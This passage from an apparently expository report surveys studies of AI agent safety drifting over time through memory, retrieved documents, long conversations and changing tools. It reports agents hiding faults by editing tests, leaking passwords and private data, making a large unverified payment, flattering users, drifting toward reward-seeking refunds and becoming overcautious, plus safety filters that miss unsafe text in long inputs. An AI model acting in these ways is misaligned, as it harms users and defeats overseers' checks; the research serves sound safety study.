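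To test whether the order of events mattered, Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the same messages, first in blocks of 50 and then one by one. Shuffling blocks left the upward trend largely intact. After the full shuffle, several designs still got worse as memory grew, though MemTree's rate dropped substantially, probably because the shape of its tree depends on which messages arrive together. The memory's contents therefore matter more than the order in which they arrived.

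The clinic could have used this method before it opened. In January, it could have replayed the previous autumn's requests to build memories of several sizes, then tested the assistant with each. Its certificate would then have covered a range of memories instead of an empty one, as long as the notes the assistant saved in use resembled those from the replay.

### Leaks, outdated facts and merged summaries

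In the office experiments, memory caused violations in three main ways. One was leakage across contexts, where information that was appropriate in one conversation appeared in another. For example, a student, James Wong, asked the registrar's assistant whether another student, James Wang, had sorted out his enrolment. The assistant had retrieved a message about Wang's enrolment and immigration status, and it replied that Wang's situation was resolved.

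*It Takes Two* (2026) reports a similar build-up on CIMemories, a benchmark in which personal details accumulate from task to task and a detail may be appropriate to share in one task but not in another. After 48 tasks, an ordinary model had leaked about 26% of the details at least once, while a model trained to judge what suits each context stayed below 5%. The rise over time is weak evidence by itself, because every task gives a detail another chance to leak. The gap between the two models is better evidence, and it shows that having a memory does not make leakage unavoidable.

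Filing notes separately by topic to prevent leaks can change what the notes mean. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) gives the example of a note saying that "she" has begun weekly therapy, where an earlier note makes it likely that "she" is the user's girlfriend. If a system files the two notes apart, a model may no longer be able to tell who is in therapy. Ignoring memory altogether would also lead to worse answers in some cases. *PersistBench* (2026) contains 100 cases in which the model needs its memory to answer well, along with 200 cases of leakage and 200 of flattery.

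Outdated facts also caused violations. In one Enron thread, the agent used an old postal code from memory although the thread contained the correction. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested this mechanism in isolation on four sizes of the open model Qwen3. In their "safety suite", the prompt always includes the current fact from an authoritative source, such as a calendar that puts a meeting in Room B. The researchers then add a remembered note placing it in Room A. Without the note, every model chose correctly at least 98% of the time. A plain outdated note cut the smallest model's accuracy by 18 percentage points and had essentially no effect on the other three.

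Hu and Ramachandran then made the same wrong note more plausible in stages, for instance by giving it a later date than the calendar entry, and the larger models did worst. This suggests that outdated memory can be dangerous even for larger models, despite the previous result.

| Model size (parameters) | Followed a plain outdated note | Followed the most plausible version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% |
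| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% |

In a separate test, dating the note a single day later than the current fact was enough to produce most of the effect. The larger models read the dates correctly, which may be why they trusted the wrong note. An old fact could easily get a new date at the clinic. If the assistant summarises January's notes in May and gives the summary a May date, Mr Novak's former doctor will look like his current one.

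Labelling each item with its source and date raised the largest model's accuracy on conflicting facts from 41% to 95%, and removing the outdated item raised it to 100%. Labels raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 49% to 79%. The same wrong statement did at least as much harm when the researchers presented it as a document, so the weakness isn't specific to memory. All four models are small by current standards, and the "calendar" was fixed text in the prompt, so the percentages may not apply to a leading model that can query a real calendar.

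Merged summaries were the third problem in the office experiments. In one example, an email set an employee's severance pay at £15,000 and another set a colleague's at £25,000. The agent's memory summarised these as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also conclude that designs which retrieve more summaries tend to have more violations, but their figures support this only weakly. The long-term memory design retrieves no summaries, yet its violation rate was among those that rose most. Generative Agents, one of their two examples of heavy summarising, retrieved mostly original text, according to their logs. The evidence that wide retrieval causes violations is stronger, but it is still only a correlation because the eight designs differ in many ways at once.

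### Diluted instructions or a habit of acting

An agent's behaviour can also change when the added memory is unrelated to the task. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested this on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work inside a user's computer and store their memory in plain text files. Each of 20 probes asked the agent to carry out a routine developer task for which it had already saved its own workflow note. The researchers left that note unchanged and added only unrelated records of ordinary developer work around it, up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments). They also planted unique fake passwords so that a simple text search could detect any exposure, without a judge.

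The experiments covered Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4, in seven combinations of model and platform. Violations increased with the amount of memory in all seven, most steeply for Haiku and least steeply for Opus. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw (two violations in 20 probes) but reached 0.30 on SecLaw (six in 20). No agent pointed out that its actions were unsafe.

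Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest two causes. The added text may dilute the safety instructions, so that they have less influence on the model, or the constant talk of settings and services may make it seem normal to handle passwords. The experiment can't separate these, because the added text was both long and about developer work. Adding equal amounts of text about gardening would have helped. (Long inputs can weaken a model's safety behaviour even without memory, as experiments on long conversations show.)

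Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did control for length in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents completed harmless tasks, stored short lessons from them, and retrieved three at a time for new tasks. On a set of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it carries out, rose from 37% to 51% with the lessons. When the researchers replaced the lessons with extra description of the same length in the system instructions, the rate was 38%. The four other models in this comparison showed the same pattern on these tasks. This is evidence against length as the explanation, although three lessons add much less text than 20,000 tokens, and longer system instructions might have reinforced the rules instead of diluting them.

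Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which a retrieved lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and found that the lesson usually described ordinary steps for completing a task. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes the same tendency in agents with misleading memories. Agents that remembered a successful workflow followed it to the end, even when that meant sharing passwords.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without those strategies in its input. Adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the attack success rate from 0.6% (one request) to 20.6% (33 requests). Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and make its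 own decision reduced the success rate to 13.1%. The model's weights stayed the same, so the added text caused the change. However, the experiment didn't test other text of the same length, so it can't show whether the strategies themselves were responsible.

Shao and colleagues also found that an agent can learn the wrong lesson from customer ratings. In 40 hand-written cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, they gave seven models a record of past actions and the feedback on each. No model behaved unsafely without the record, but with it, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best past ratings, against the interests of the customer or the company, in more than 60% of cases.

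In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly. It was steady until the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had collapsed, because the agent now associated refunds with good ratings. This was a single simulation with ten test questions at each stage, but it shows that an operator can't always predict next month's violation rate from the trend of the last few months.

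Experience can also make an agent more cautious. When Zhao and colleagues let agents remember refusing harmful requests, the attack success rate rose less, but the agents also began to refuse harmless ones. At the clinic, remembering a few refusals might help the assistant protect Mrs Ortiz's privacy but also lead it to refuse to tell her son the time of her appointment.

### Harmless notes applied to the wrong task

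A note can be accurate, recent and about the right person and still cause harm if the agent applies it too widely. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested this with five Claude models and GPT-5.6. In one experiment, a user asked for a minor coding chore, such as deleting old benchmark results. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to go ahead without checking. The agent then wrote a note for future sessions. In one case, it wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a new session, the agent got an unrelated task that contained a problem. With that note loaded, Sonnet 4.6 sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account in ten out of ten trials. Without the note, it raised the problem every time.

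The results below cover 100 everyday tasks in areas such as medical care, housing and immigration. In each task, the agent should have checked with the user before acting. The transcript column shows the results when the agent received the original conversation instead of its own note.

| Model | Unsafe actions without memory | With the transcript | With its own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
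| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

Liang and colleagues found two kinds of error. Agents wrote notes that were broader than what the user had said, and they applied notes, even narrow ones, where they didn't belong. A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the original instruction. But notes with a fairly narrow scope still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest ones. The clinic therefore couldn't make its assistant safe just by having someone delete the notes that sounded too broad.

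Memory also skewed the agents' feedback. After a distressed user asked for kindness, agents noted the request and later judged that user's unrelated work too generously. Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem in 55% of comparisons, up from 21%, and missed 29% of errors in the user's mathematics, up from 22%. Notes about users who had suffered from careless praise made agents too critical. With these notes, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

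In the coding experiments, agents applied a procedure they had learned to cases where it was wrong. They first repaired outdated software tests, correctly, by changing what each test expected. Later, when tests correctly detected a broken safeguard, many agents changed those tests too, which hid the fault. Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 82% of cases when it had notes from ten repair sessions, compared with 3% without memory and 1% with raw transcripts.

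As Opus 4.8 accumulated memory, the share of faults it hid rose from 7% after one session to 41% after ten, then fell to 18% after fifteen. Each figure rests on only six sets of notes, so the wording of a few notes may explain much of the variation.

Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, hid only 5% of faults when it had notes and rarely skipped a check. But notes still affected how it judged arguments. After a request for strict feedback, it claimed to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, up from at most 4%. Upgrading to a stronger model may therefore remove one of these problems but not another.

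### What the different designs isolate

The experiments trade realism for control in different ways.

| Experiment | Source of the memory | Comparison | Mechanism it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues, office assistants | Long streams of messages | No memory, and memories of different lengths | Leakage and outdated facts; merged summaries in individual cases |
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues, OpenClaw and SecLaw | Unrelated text around a fixed note | Less unrelated text | Diluted instructions, or risky work coming to seem normal |
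| Shao and colleagues | The agent's own strategies, or hand-written records | No memory | Copying whatever succeeded or earned good ratings |
| Liang and colleagues | The agent's own notes or transcripts | No memory | Applying a note too widely |
| Hu and Ramachandran | Notes written by the researchers | No note, and notes with altered features | Outdated facts |

Hu and Ramachandran wrote every note themselves, so they can attribute a wrong answer to a single feature, such as a date, but can't say how often an agent would save such a note. The experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues most closely resembles months of office work, but their agents' memories differ in so many respects that it is harder to tell which difference caused the harm. Liang and colleagues chose later tasks outside each note's proper scope, so their percentages describe how an agent behaves once a note and a task conflict,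 not how often such conflicts occur. None of these experiments followed an agent in actual use.

The mechanisms also call for different remedies, some of which conflict. Liang and colleagues' agents usually did less harm with the original conversation than with their own summary of it. But a system that keeps every conversation word for word and searches them all can leak more. In the office experiments, agents with short-term memory leaked little, but they forgot things the user may want them to remember.

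### A warning before the answer

When memory causes a leak, the agent must have retrieved the wrong information first, so Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that runs after retrieval but before the model writes its answer. It compares the people and details in the request with those in each retrieved item, and also uses the items' age and similarity. If it predicts a violation, the system can remove the suspect items, answer without memory or send the request for verification.

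On probes about people and conversations that it had not been trained on, the monitor caught nearly all the violations, with a recall of 0.970 for the medical practice and 0.984 for the registrar. Its F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of alarms that are correct, were much lower, at 0.692 and 0.573. This means that only about 54% of alarms were correct at the medical practice and 40% at the registrar's office. The real shares are probably lower, since the violations it had to predict were those reported by the over-sensitive judge. On ordinary requests, where violations are rarer than among the hard probes, a larger share of alarms would be false. An operator may accept many false alarms if the system only has to answer without memory each time, but not if a member of staff has to deal with each one.

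The monitor is better at catching leaks than at catching notes that an agent applies too widely. For example, a note that a user dislikes being asked for confirmation is about the right user and reveals nothing confidential, so comparing names and details would probably not flag it. To catch this problem, the clinic would have to copy the assistant's current memory and run the same probes with and without it, including tasks unrelated to the notes.

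## Experiments on retrieved documents and long conversations

Besides its own notes, the clinic's assistant reads documents from the shared folder. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and it usually works in three steps.

1. Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the documents into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
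2. When a question arrives, the program converts it in the same way and picks the few passages closest to it. (Some systems match words instead.)
3. The code adds those passages to the model's input, as it did with the clinic's rule on relatives who call.

RAG lets a model use new information without retraining, and it makes invented answers less common. It might also seem to make a system safer, because an operator can keep harmful material out of the documents.

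### Unsafe answers from safe documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models from 2023 and 2024 on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered each question twice, once from its own knowledge and once with instructions to rely on five paragraphs retrieved from English Wikipedia. The researchers used a safety filter, Llama Guard 2, to judge the answers.

Llama-3-8B, a small open model, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of questions without retrieval and 9.2% with it. Harmful passages explain only part of the rise. Two AI judges found harmful material in 5.3% of the retrieved sets of passages, but the model also gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of the questions whose passages were all safe. These questions accounted for 81.8% of its unsafe answers because safe sets were much more common.

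| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

A test without documents would not have shown a difference in safety between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B, but with safe documents Llama gave unsafe answers about eleven times as often as Claude. Gemma gave fewer unsafe answers when it had safe documents, but probably more because it read them poorly than because it was cautious, since it also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the passages.

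An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when working from safe documents, and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put innocent information to a harmful use, such as turning an article about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Sometimes it added harmful details from its own knowledge, even though it had been told to use only the documents. A single document was enough to change a model's behaviour, and more documents tended to make the model less safe.

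The experiment changed the instructions as well as the input, since only the models with documents were told to answer from them. A second version of the instructions, which also let the models use their own knowledge, gave nearly the same results. But both versions asked for an answer based on the documents, so that instruction may account for some of the rise.

Retrieval also changed which attacks worked. An and colleagues used a program to search for strings of text that make Llama-3-8B comply when added to a harmful question. Most strings that worked without documents failed when documents were included. Strings developed against one fixed set of passages also worked less well in a live system, because adding the string to the question changed the search results. If the clinic's testers repeated January's successful attacks in June and saw them fail, the reason could be a change in the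 folder, and other attacks might now succeed.

### Harmful content or sheer length

There are two main explanations for why documents make a model less safe. One is that the documents supply harmful information or make the model more likely to give it. The other is that any long input weakens the effect of safety training, which mostly uses short exchanges. A 2025 paper by Yu and colleagues on AI agents that search for information concludes that the decline in safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself", which counts against the first explanation.

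Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the explanations by changing the documents and keeping the questions the same. They put 346 harmful questions to five open models under four conditions:

- no documents;
- one Wikipedia article that contained the harmful answer;
- two or three articles on the same topic that did not contain it;
- up to three random articles on harmless subjects.

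The researchers gave the articles to the model directly, so a system could not look safe just because its search had missed the dangerous article. The table shows how often each model's answers contained the specific harmful information the questions asked for.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
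| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three safety filters also judged by majority vote whether each answer was harmful. All five models gave harmful answers most often when they had the article containing the answer. With articles on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often, while Phi gave them slightly more often and Qwen clearly more often. Random articles led to the safest answers overall.

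One article with the answer did far more harm than three without it, which is good evidence that content matters more than length, at least for inputs of this size. The evidence that length has no effect is weaker. The models were told to use only the documents, so a model given three articles about gardens and birds could decline because the articles lacked the answer, and many refusals gave that reason. Such a refusal reveals little about whether the model would otherwise have helped. The random articles could also be much shorter. In the benchmark's published sample entry, they total about 8,000 characters, compared with about 34,000 for the articles on the same topic.

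The two studies' results on safe documents seem to conflict. Such documents made most of An and colleagues' models less safe, but only one of Indira Saravanan and Fraser's five clearly so. The studies defined "safe" differently, which may explain part of the difference. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded same-topic articles that even partly answered the question. An and colleagues excluded passages that two judges had flagged as harmful, so they may have kept innocent passages that were still useful to someone with bad intentions, like the one about GPS trackers. The studies also used different models and different amounts of text, and neither tested this explanation.

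Retrieved documents can make Qwen's responses less safe even when they don't contain the answer. Asked how to disperse a chemical agent, Qwen refused when it had no documents. With articles on the same topic, it noted that they lacked the information but listed the steps anyway. With random articles, it noted that the information was missing and gave no steps. Qwen went from third safest of the five models without documents to least safe with articles on the topic of the question.

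These results suggest that one new document in the clinic's folder can matter more than a hundred others. If a doctor saves a dosing chart there, the assistant can retrieve an answer it didn't have in January. This is only an analogy, because RAG-Safety-Bench leaves out privacy and specialised advice such as medical advice, the subjects of the clinic's two main requirements.

### Safety filters on long texts

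Many operators add a safety filter, a separate model that labels questions or answers as safe or unsafe. Developers train and test these filters mostly on short texts.

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short passages already labelled safe or unsafe inside harmless Wikipedia text, making inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. It tested 13 filters, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, for 15 sets of results. The table shows the share of unsafe passages that some of the filters caught.

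| Filter | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 63% | 33% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 15% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0.1% |
| **Average of all 15** | **73%** | **61%** | **44%** | **31%** | **23%** |

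The average fell by 50 percentage points, while the share of safe passages that the filters correctly passed barely changed. A filter's result on short texts poorly predicted its result on long ones. At 256 words WildGuard caught slightly more than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, but at 4,096 words WildGuard caught 14% and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard caught 81%. Chen and colleagues counted unreadable outputs as errors, along with wrong verdicts, and about 40% of WildGuard's outputs were unreadable at the greatest length. A few filters, such as NemotronGuardV2, recovered slightly at the greatest lengths.

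Adding harmless text makes the input longer, but it also makes the unsafe passage a smaller share of the whole. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues filled other inputs with copies of the unsafe passage, so that its share stayed the same at every length. Detection then fell from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% when the filler was harmless. Dilution therefore appears to reduce detection more than length does. The test may understate the effect of length, though, because each additional copy gives the filter another chance to detect the unsafe passage.

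A further test supports dilution. When six of the filters processed only the unsafe passage from a long input, detection rose from 48% to 70%. When they processed only an equal amount of harmless filler, it fell to 24%. This makes dilution a more plausible reason why agents with large memories leaked passwords, but the result may not apply to those agents because they had to follow safety rules rather than label a text.

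One possible remedy for dilution is to cut a long text into pieces, check each one, and flag the whole text if any piece is unsafe. Chen and colleagues based the size of the pieces on the input's length and left some inputs whole. Across five test sets, this method raised the six filters' scores by an average of 22 points, although PolyGuard, which already performed well, did not improve.

Checking a long text in separate pieces can raise more false alarms. A text of 32,768 words makes 64 pieces of 512 words. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one piece in 47% of harmless texts of that length. The filter can also miss harm that is spread over several pieces.

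The weakness affects research as well as products. LlamaGuard3-8B and WildGuard were two of the three judges in RAG-Safety-Bench, where answers could be about 750 words long. These judges may have missed a single dangerous paragraph in a long, otherwise cautious answer, so the true rates of harmful answers could be higher than reported.

### Long conversations

The harmless filler in a long input can also be earlier conversation. In tests by Chen and colleagues that used real chats instead of the Wikipedia text, the six filters' average detection rate fell from 69% at 256 words to 27% at 32,768 words.

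OpenAI has acknowledged a similar problem in ChatGPT. *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) states that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The model's weights don't change during a conversation, so the degradation is in how much the training influences its answers. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened.

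Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new test using long conversations selected because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable on them.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further gains in long conversations, with safe responses improving by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gave no baseline, so the 50% could mean half as many unsafe responses or 50% more safe ones, and it can't be compared with the earlier 95%. OpenAI also introduced short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, a use of memory that should make a system safer.

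All these gains came from changing the product. An operator that runs a fixed copy of a model on its own server, as the clinic does, gets them only if it replaces the model, and then it needs a new certificate.

OpenAI's tests don't show that length causes the failures. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.1 system card that the hard test conversations are typically very long and contain undesirable answers from earlier models. A model that fails such a test may be copying those answers. To measure the effect of length, OpenAI would have to compare these conversations with equally long ones in which all the earlier answers were good.

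Test sets can make length a proxy for harm in other ways. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, note that in CoSafe, an earlier collection, every unsafe conversation has three user messages and every safe one has a single message. A program that only counts messages would therefore get a perfect score. In their own test set, every conversation, safe or unsafe, has eight user messages.

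Each new conversation starts with an empty transcript, so this weakness does not build up over the months on its own. But it raises the violation rate if people start having longer conversations. That could easily happen at the clinic, where the users in January were receptionists with a caller waiting and the users in June include patients at home.

### The same system with a changed corpus

These experiments mostly compare retrieval with no retrieval, or short inputs with long ones. The clinic needs a comparison between two versions of the same folder, because its assistant had the folder in both January and June but the contents changed. The closest experiments measure whether answers change or stay correct, but not whether they are safe.

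In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) kept a question-answering system fixed and made its collection of web pages about seven times larger. They asked 400 factual questions twice with each collection. Answers from the small and large collections disagreed in meaning 21% of the time. But two answers from the same collection disagreed 11% of the time, so only about 10 percentage points came from the new pages. If they had asked each question only once per collection, the effect of the new pages would have looked about twice as large.

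Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because gains offset most of the losses. Of 800 comparisons, 46 went from a correct answer to an incorrect one, and 34 went the other way. A violation rate could likewise stay stable while the violations themselves change. For example, the total might stay the same if the clinic's assistant stopped revealing appointments but began to reveal unpaid bills. Still, correctness did not change in most comparisons, even though an average of only 1.2 of the eight pages retrieved for a question were the same before and after.

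Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, made smaller, artificial changes, such as adding typing errors, irrelevant sentences or statements that contradicted a document. Some of their other changes affected the search settings instead of the documents. They expected a system to keep its answer when the relevant facts stayed the same, and to update it or acknowledge the conflict when they changed. Across five sets of questions and about 28,500 tests, the systems failed to do this 5% to 10% of the time on average. Failure rates were highest for contradictory statements, at 12% to 28%. The researchers kept only questions that the system had answered correctly at the start, so they could detect answers getting worse but not better.

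Contradictions also arise when people save a new version of a document without deleting the old one. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes a system that tracks versions and answers 94.4% of questions about such collections correctly. The system beat ordinary retrieval by 27 to 54 percentage points on software documentation. If the clinic's folder contains both an old and a new rule on relatives who call, ordinary retrieval may well return the wrong one.

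Real documents can also change a good deal without becoming less useful. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compares 2024 and 2025 copies of the documentation for LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. Answering 203 questions from programmers required 640 facts, and only one of them lacked support in the 2025 copy. This does not show that a model would have used the information correctly.

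Searches of the literature have not found a study that tests the same fixed system with an earlier and a later copy of the same documents and counts safety violations with each. An and colleagues list collections that change, such as news articles, as an open problem. *DRAGOn* (2025), a benchmark based on regularly updated Russian news, notes that test results may not be reproducible once the documents have changed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests after every major update to the documents, to look for weaker refusals and more leaks. This would supply the missing measurements, but it is still only a proposal.

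The clinic could run this experiment if it had kept a copy of January's folder. It would send the assistant the same requests several times with January's folder and several times with the current one, keeping the memory empty and the tool results the same. January's 3,000 cases would not be enough, because few of them would retrieve anything saved since then. To test whether the assistant reveals the spreadsheet of unpaid bills, someone would have to write a request about a bill.

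## Measurements of tools that change behind the same name

The clinic can keep a copy of January's folder because the documents are on its own server, but it usually can't copy its tools, which other organisations write, update and often run. The model never receives the tool itself. Under MCP, a tool call works in four steps.

1. The application asks a server, meaning a program that offers tools, what it has, and passes the list to the model. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description and the arguments that the tool accepts.
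2. The model chooses a tool and writes a call, which consists of the tool's name and values for its arguments.
3. The application sends the call to whichever copy of the server is running at that moment.
4. The server's program carries out the call and returns a result, which the application adds to the model's input.

*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) points out that an ordinary tool call doesn't identify the release whose description the model read. The model also can't check which program will run. A tool can therefore change in three ways, and an update may combine them.

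| What changes | At the clinic | Does the tool's definition change? |
|---|---|---|
| The description | The text now recommends the appointment tool for any question about a patient | Yes |
| The permitted arguments | The tool now also accepts a relative's phone number in place of the patient's name | Yes |
| Behaviour alone | The tool now returns the reason for a visit along with the time | No |

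### How often published tools change

Anyone can list a server in MCP's official public registry. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) covers all 21,643 servers listed there in August 2026. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, the packages to install or the address of a hosted server, and 40.6% had a silent change, in which the description or address changed but the server's identifiers did not. About 370 servers moved to a different host under the same name, though this may often mean only a new hosting company.

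In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the same registry for 89 days. About 75% of servers never changed their entry, and the busiest 5% made 61% of all changes. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. If each day's changes had fallen on servers at random, 35.8% of servers would have changed within 30 days (1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰), but only 11.9% did, because the same servers kept changing. The daily rate therefore makes it easy to overestimate how fast a check goes out of date. New servers changed most. In one group that Bharti followed for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 servers a day in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

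Neither study covers the tools themselves, because the registry does not store tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,273 versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. These figures cover each server's whole history, so they don't give a monthly rate. In a separate sample of hosted servers, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks, but such failures are easier to notice than changes to a tool that still responds.

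### The same call with two effects

GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, publishes an MCP server that lets agents create repositories, the folders that hold a project's code. Suppose an agent calls the tool `create_repository` with only the name "project-x", leaving out the optional argument `private`.

In version 1.3.0, the description of the visibility argument for `create_repository` was "Whether repo should be private", and it didn't state what happens if the argument is missing. The program treated a missing value as false and created a public repository. SamMorrowDrums (2026) explained in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted* that agents could therefore publish source code and configuration by accident. The project accepted the fix on 15 June, and GitHub (2026) published version 1.4.0 two days later. The same call now creates a private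 repository, and the description gives the default.

For an agent required to keep code confidential, this update lowers the violation rate without any change to the agent. The danger is that a call written for 1.4.0 may run on 1.3.0. A model given the 1.4.0 description can correctly leave out `private` when creating a private repository. If the operator returns to 1.3.0 while the call is waiting for a person's approval, the approved call creates a public repository.

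Kim and Kang reproduced this locally, with a recorder in place of GitHub's service. They ran two old and two new copies of the server together, as can happen halfway through an update, behind a program that distributed calls at random. Every call written for 1.4.0 that reached 1.3.0 produced a request for a public repository. Either keeping each session on one version or explicitly setting `private` to true prevented the mismatch.

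They found similar differences between releases of three other servers.

| Server | Call | Older release | Newer release | Relevant definition changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Create a repository, with visibility left out | Public | Private | Yes |
| Azure (Microsoft's cloud) | Create a resource, with the network setting left out | Open to public networks | Closed to them | Yes |
| Reference Git (version control) | Compare files, with an argument that Git can mistake for an option | Creates a file | Refuses | No |
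| DBHub (databases) | Change a database in read-only mode | Changes it | Refuses | No |

In all four cases the newer release was safer, so an operator who had pinned the older one would have kept the fault. The DBHub case also qualifies the earlier argument for limits outside the model. A read-only mode inside the tool depends on the tool's code, which an update can break or repair, so the clinic is better off with an account that the record system restricts.

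Setting every important argument explicitly isn't a complete remedy either. It can't help with the Git and DBHub calls, whose text was the same for both releases, and the network setting had no effect in the older Azure releases even when a call included it.

Kim and Kang also wrote programs that read a server's source code and work out what a particular call would do. They tested these programs on 32 releases, eight from each of four servers. The programs handled 29 releases without adjustment and referred the other three to a person because the code had moved. Kim and Kang chose releases on either side of known changes, so the results don't show how often such changes occur.

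In a test by Kim and Kang, checking each call separately allowed safe work that a strict version pin stopped. They prepared six approved calls under version 1.4.0 of the GitHub tool, three with `private` set to true and three without it, and then left only version 1.3.0 running. The strict pin stopped all six calls. Approving the older release as a whole let all six through, including three that created public repositories. The call-by-call check completed the three safe calls and stopped the other three.

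### Replies that change under a version pin

A version pin is the obvious safeguard against unwanted updates. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well pins keep a tool's replies from changing. They installed 16 published servers at exact versions and compared the replies of 59 tools over eleven weeks.

1. They sent each tool a set of valid probes three times over and saved the replies.
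2. They removed details that always vary, such as timestamps and request numbers, and put the remaining fields in a standard order.
3. They sent exactly the same probes again after one day, after 22 days and on nine later dates up to day 77.
4. They scored the difference between old and new replies from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).
5. They counted a tool as changed only if this difference exceeded the differences among its own three original replies.

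After one day, 12 tools had given different replies, but the last step showed that only four had really changed. Two others differed because of faults in the test set-up, and the remaining six were within their normal variation. By day 22, seven tools had changed, and the number stayed there.

| Tools | Difference from the original replies | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Steady or fluctuating, at levels from about 0.2 to 1.0 | New weather data |
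| A tool that recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation | 0.10 after one day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 from day 55 | Apparently the documentation service behind the tool |
| Two file tools and one demonstration tool | 1.00, 1.00 and 0.80 from day 22 | A reinstallation at the same versions |

The reinstalled servers depended on a library that checks arguments. Their developers had allowed a range of versions of that library, and after the reinstallation its error messages had a different form. A lockfile, which records the exact version of every library, would probably have prevented this, but it would not have kept the weather or the documentation service the same. A customer also cannot pin the version of a server that runs on somebody else's computer, and about 36% of the version records in Kraishan's census list an address for such a server.

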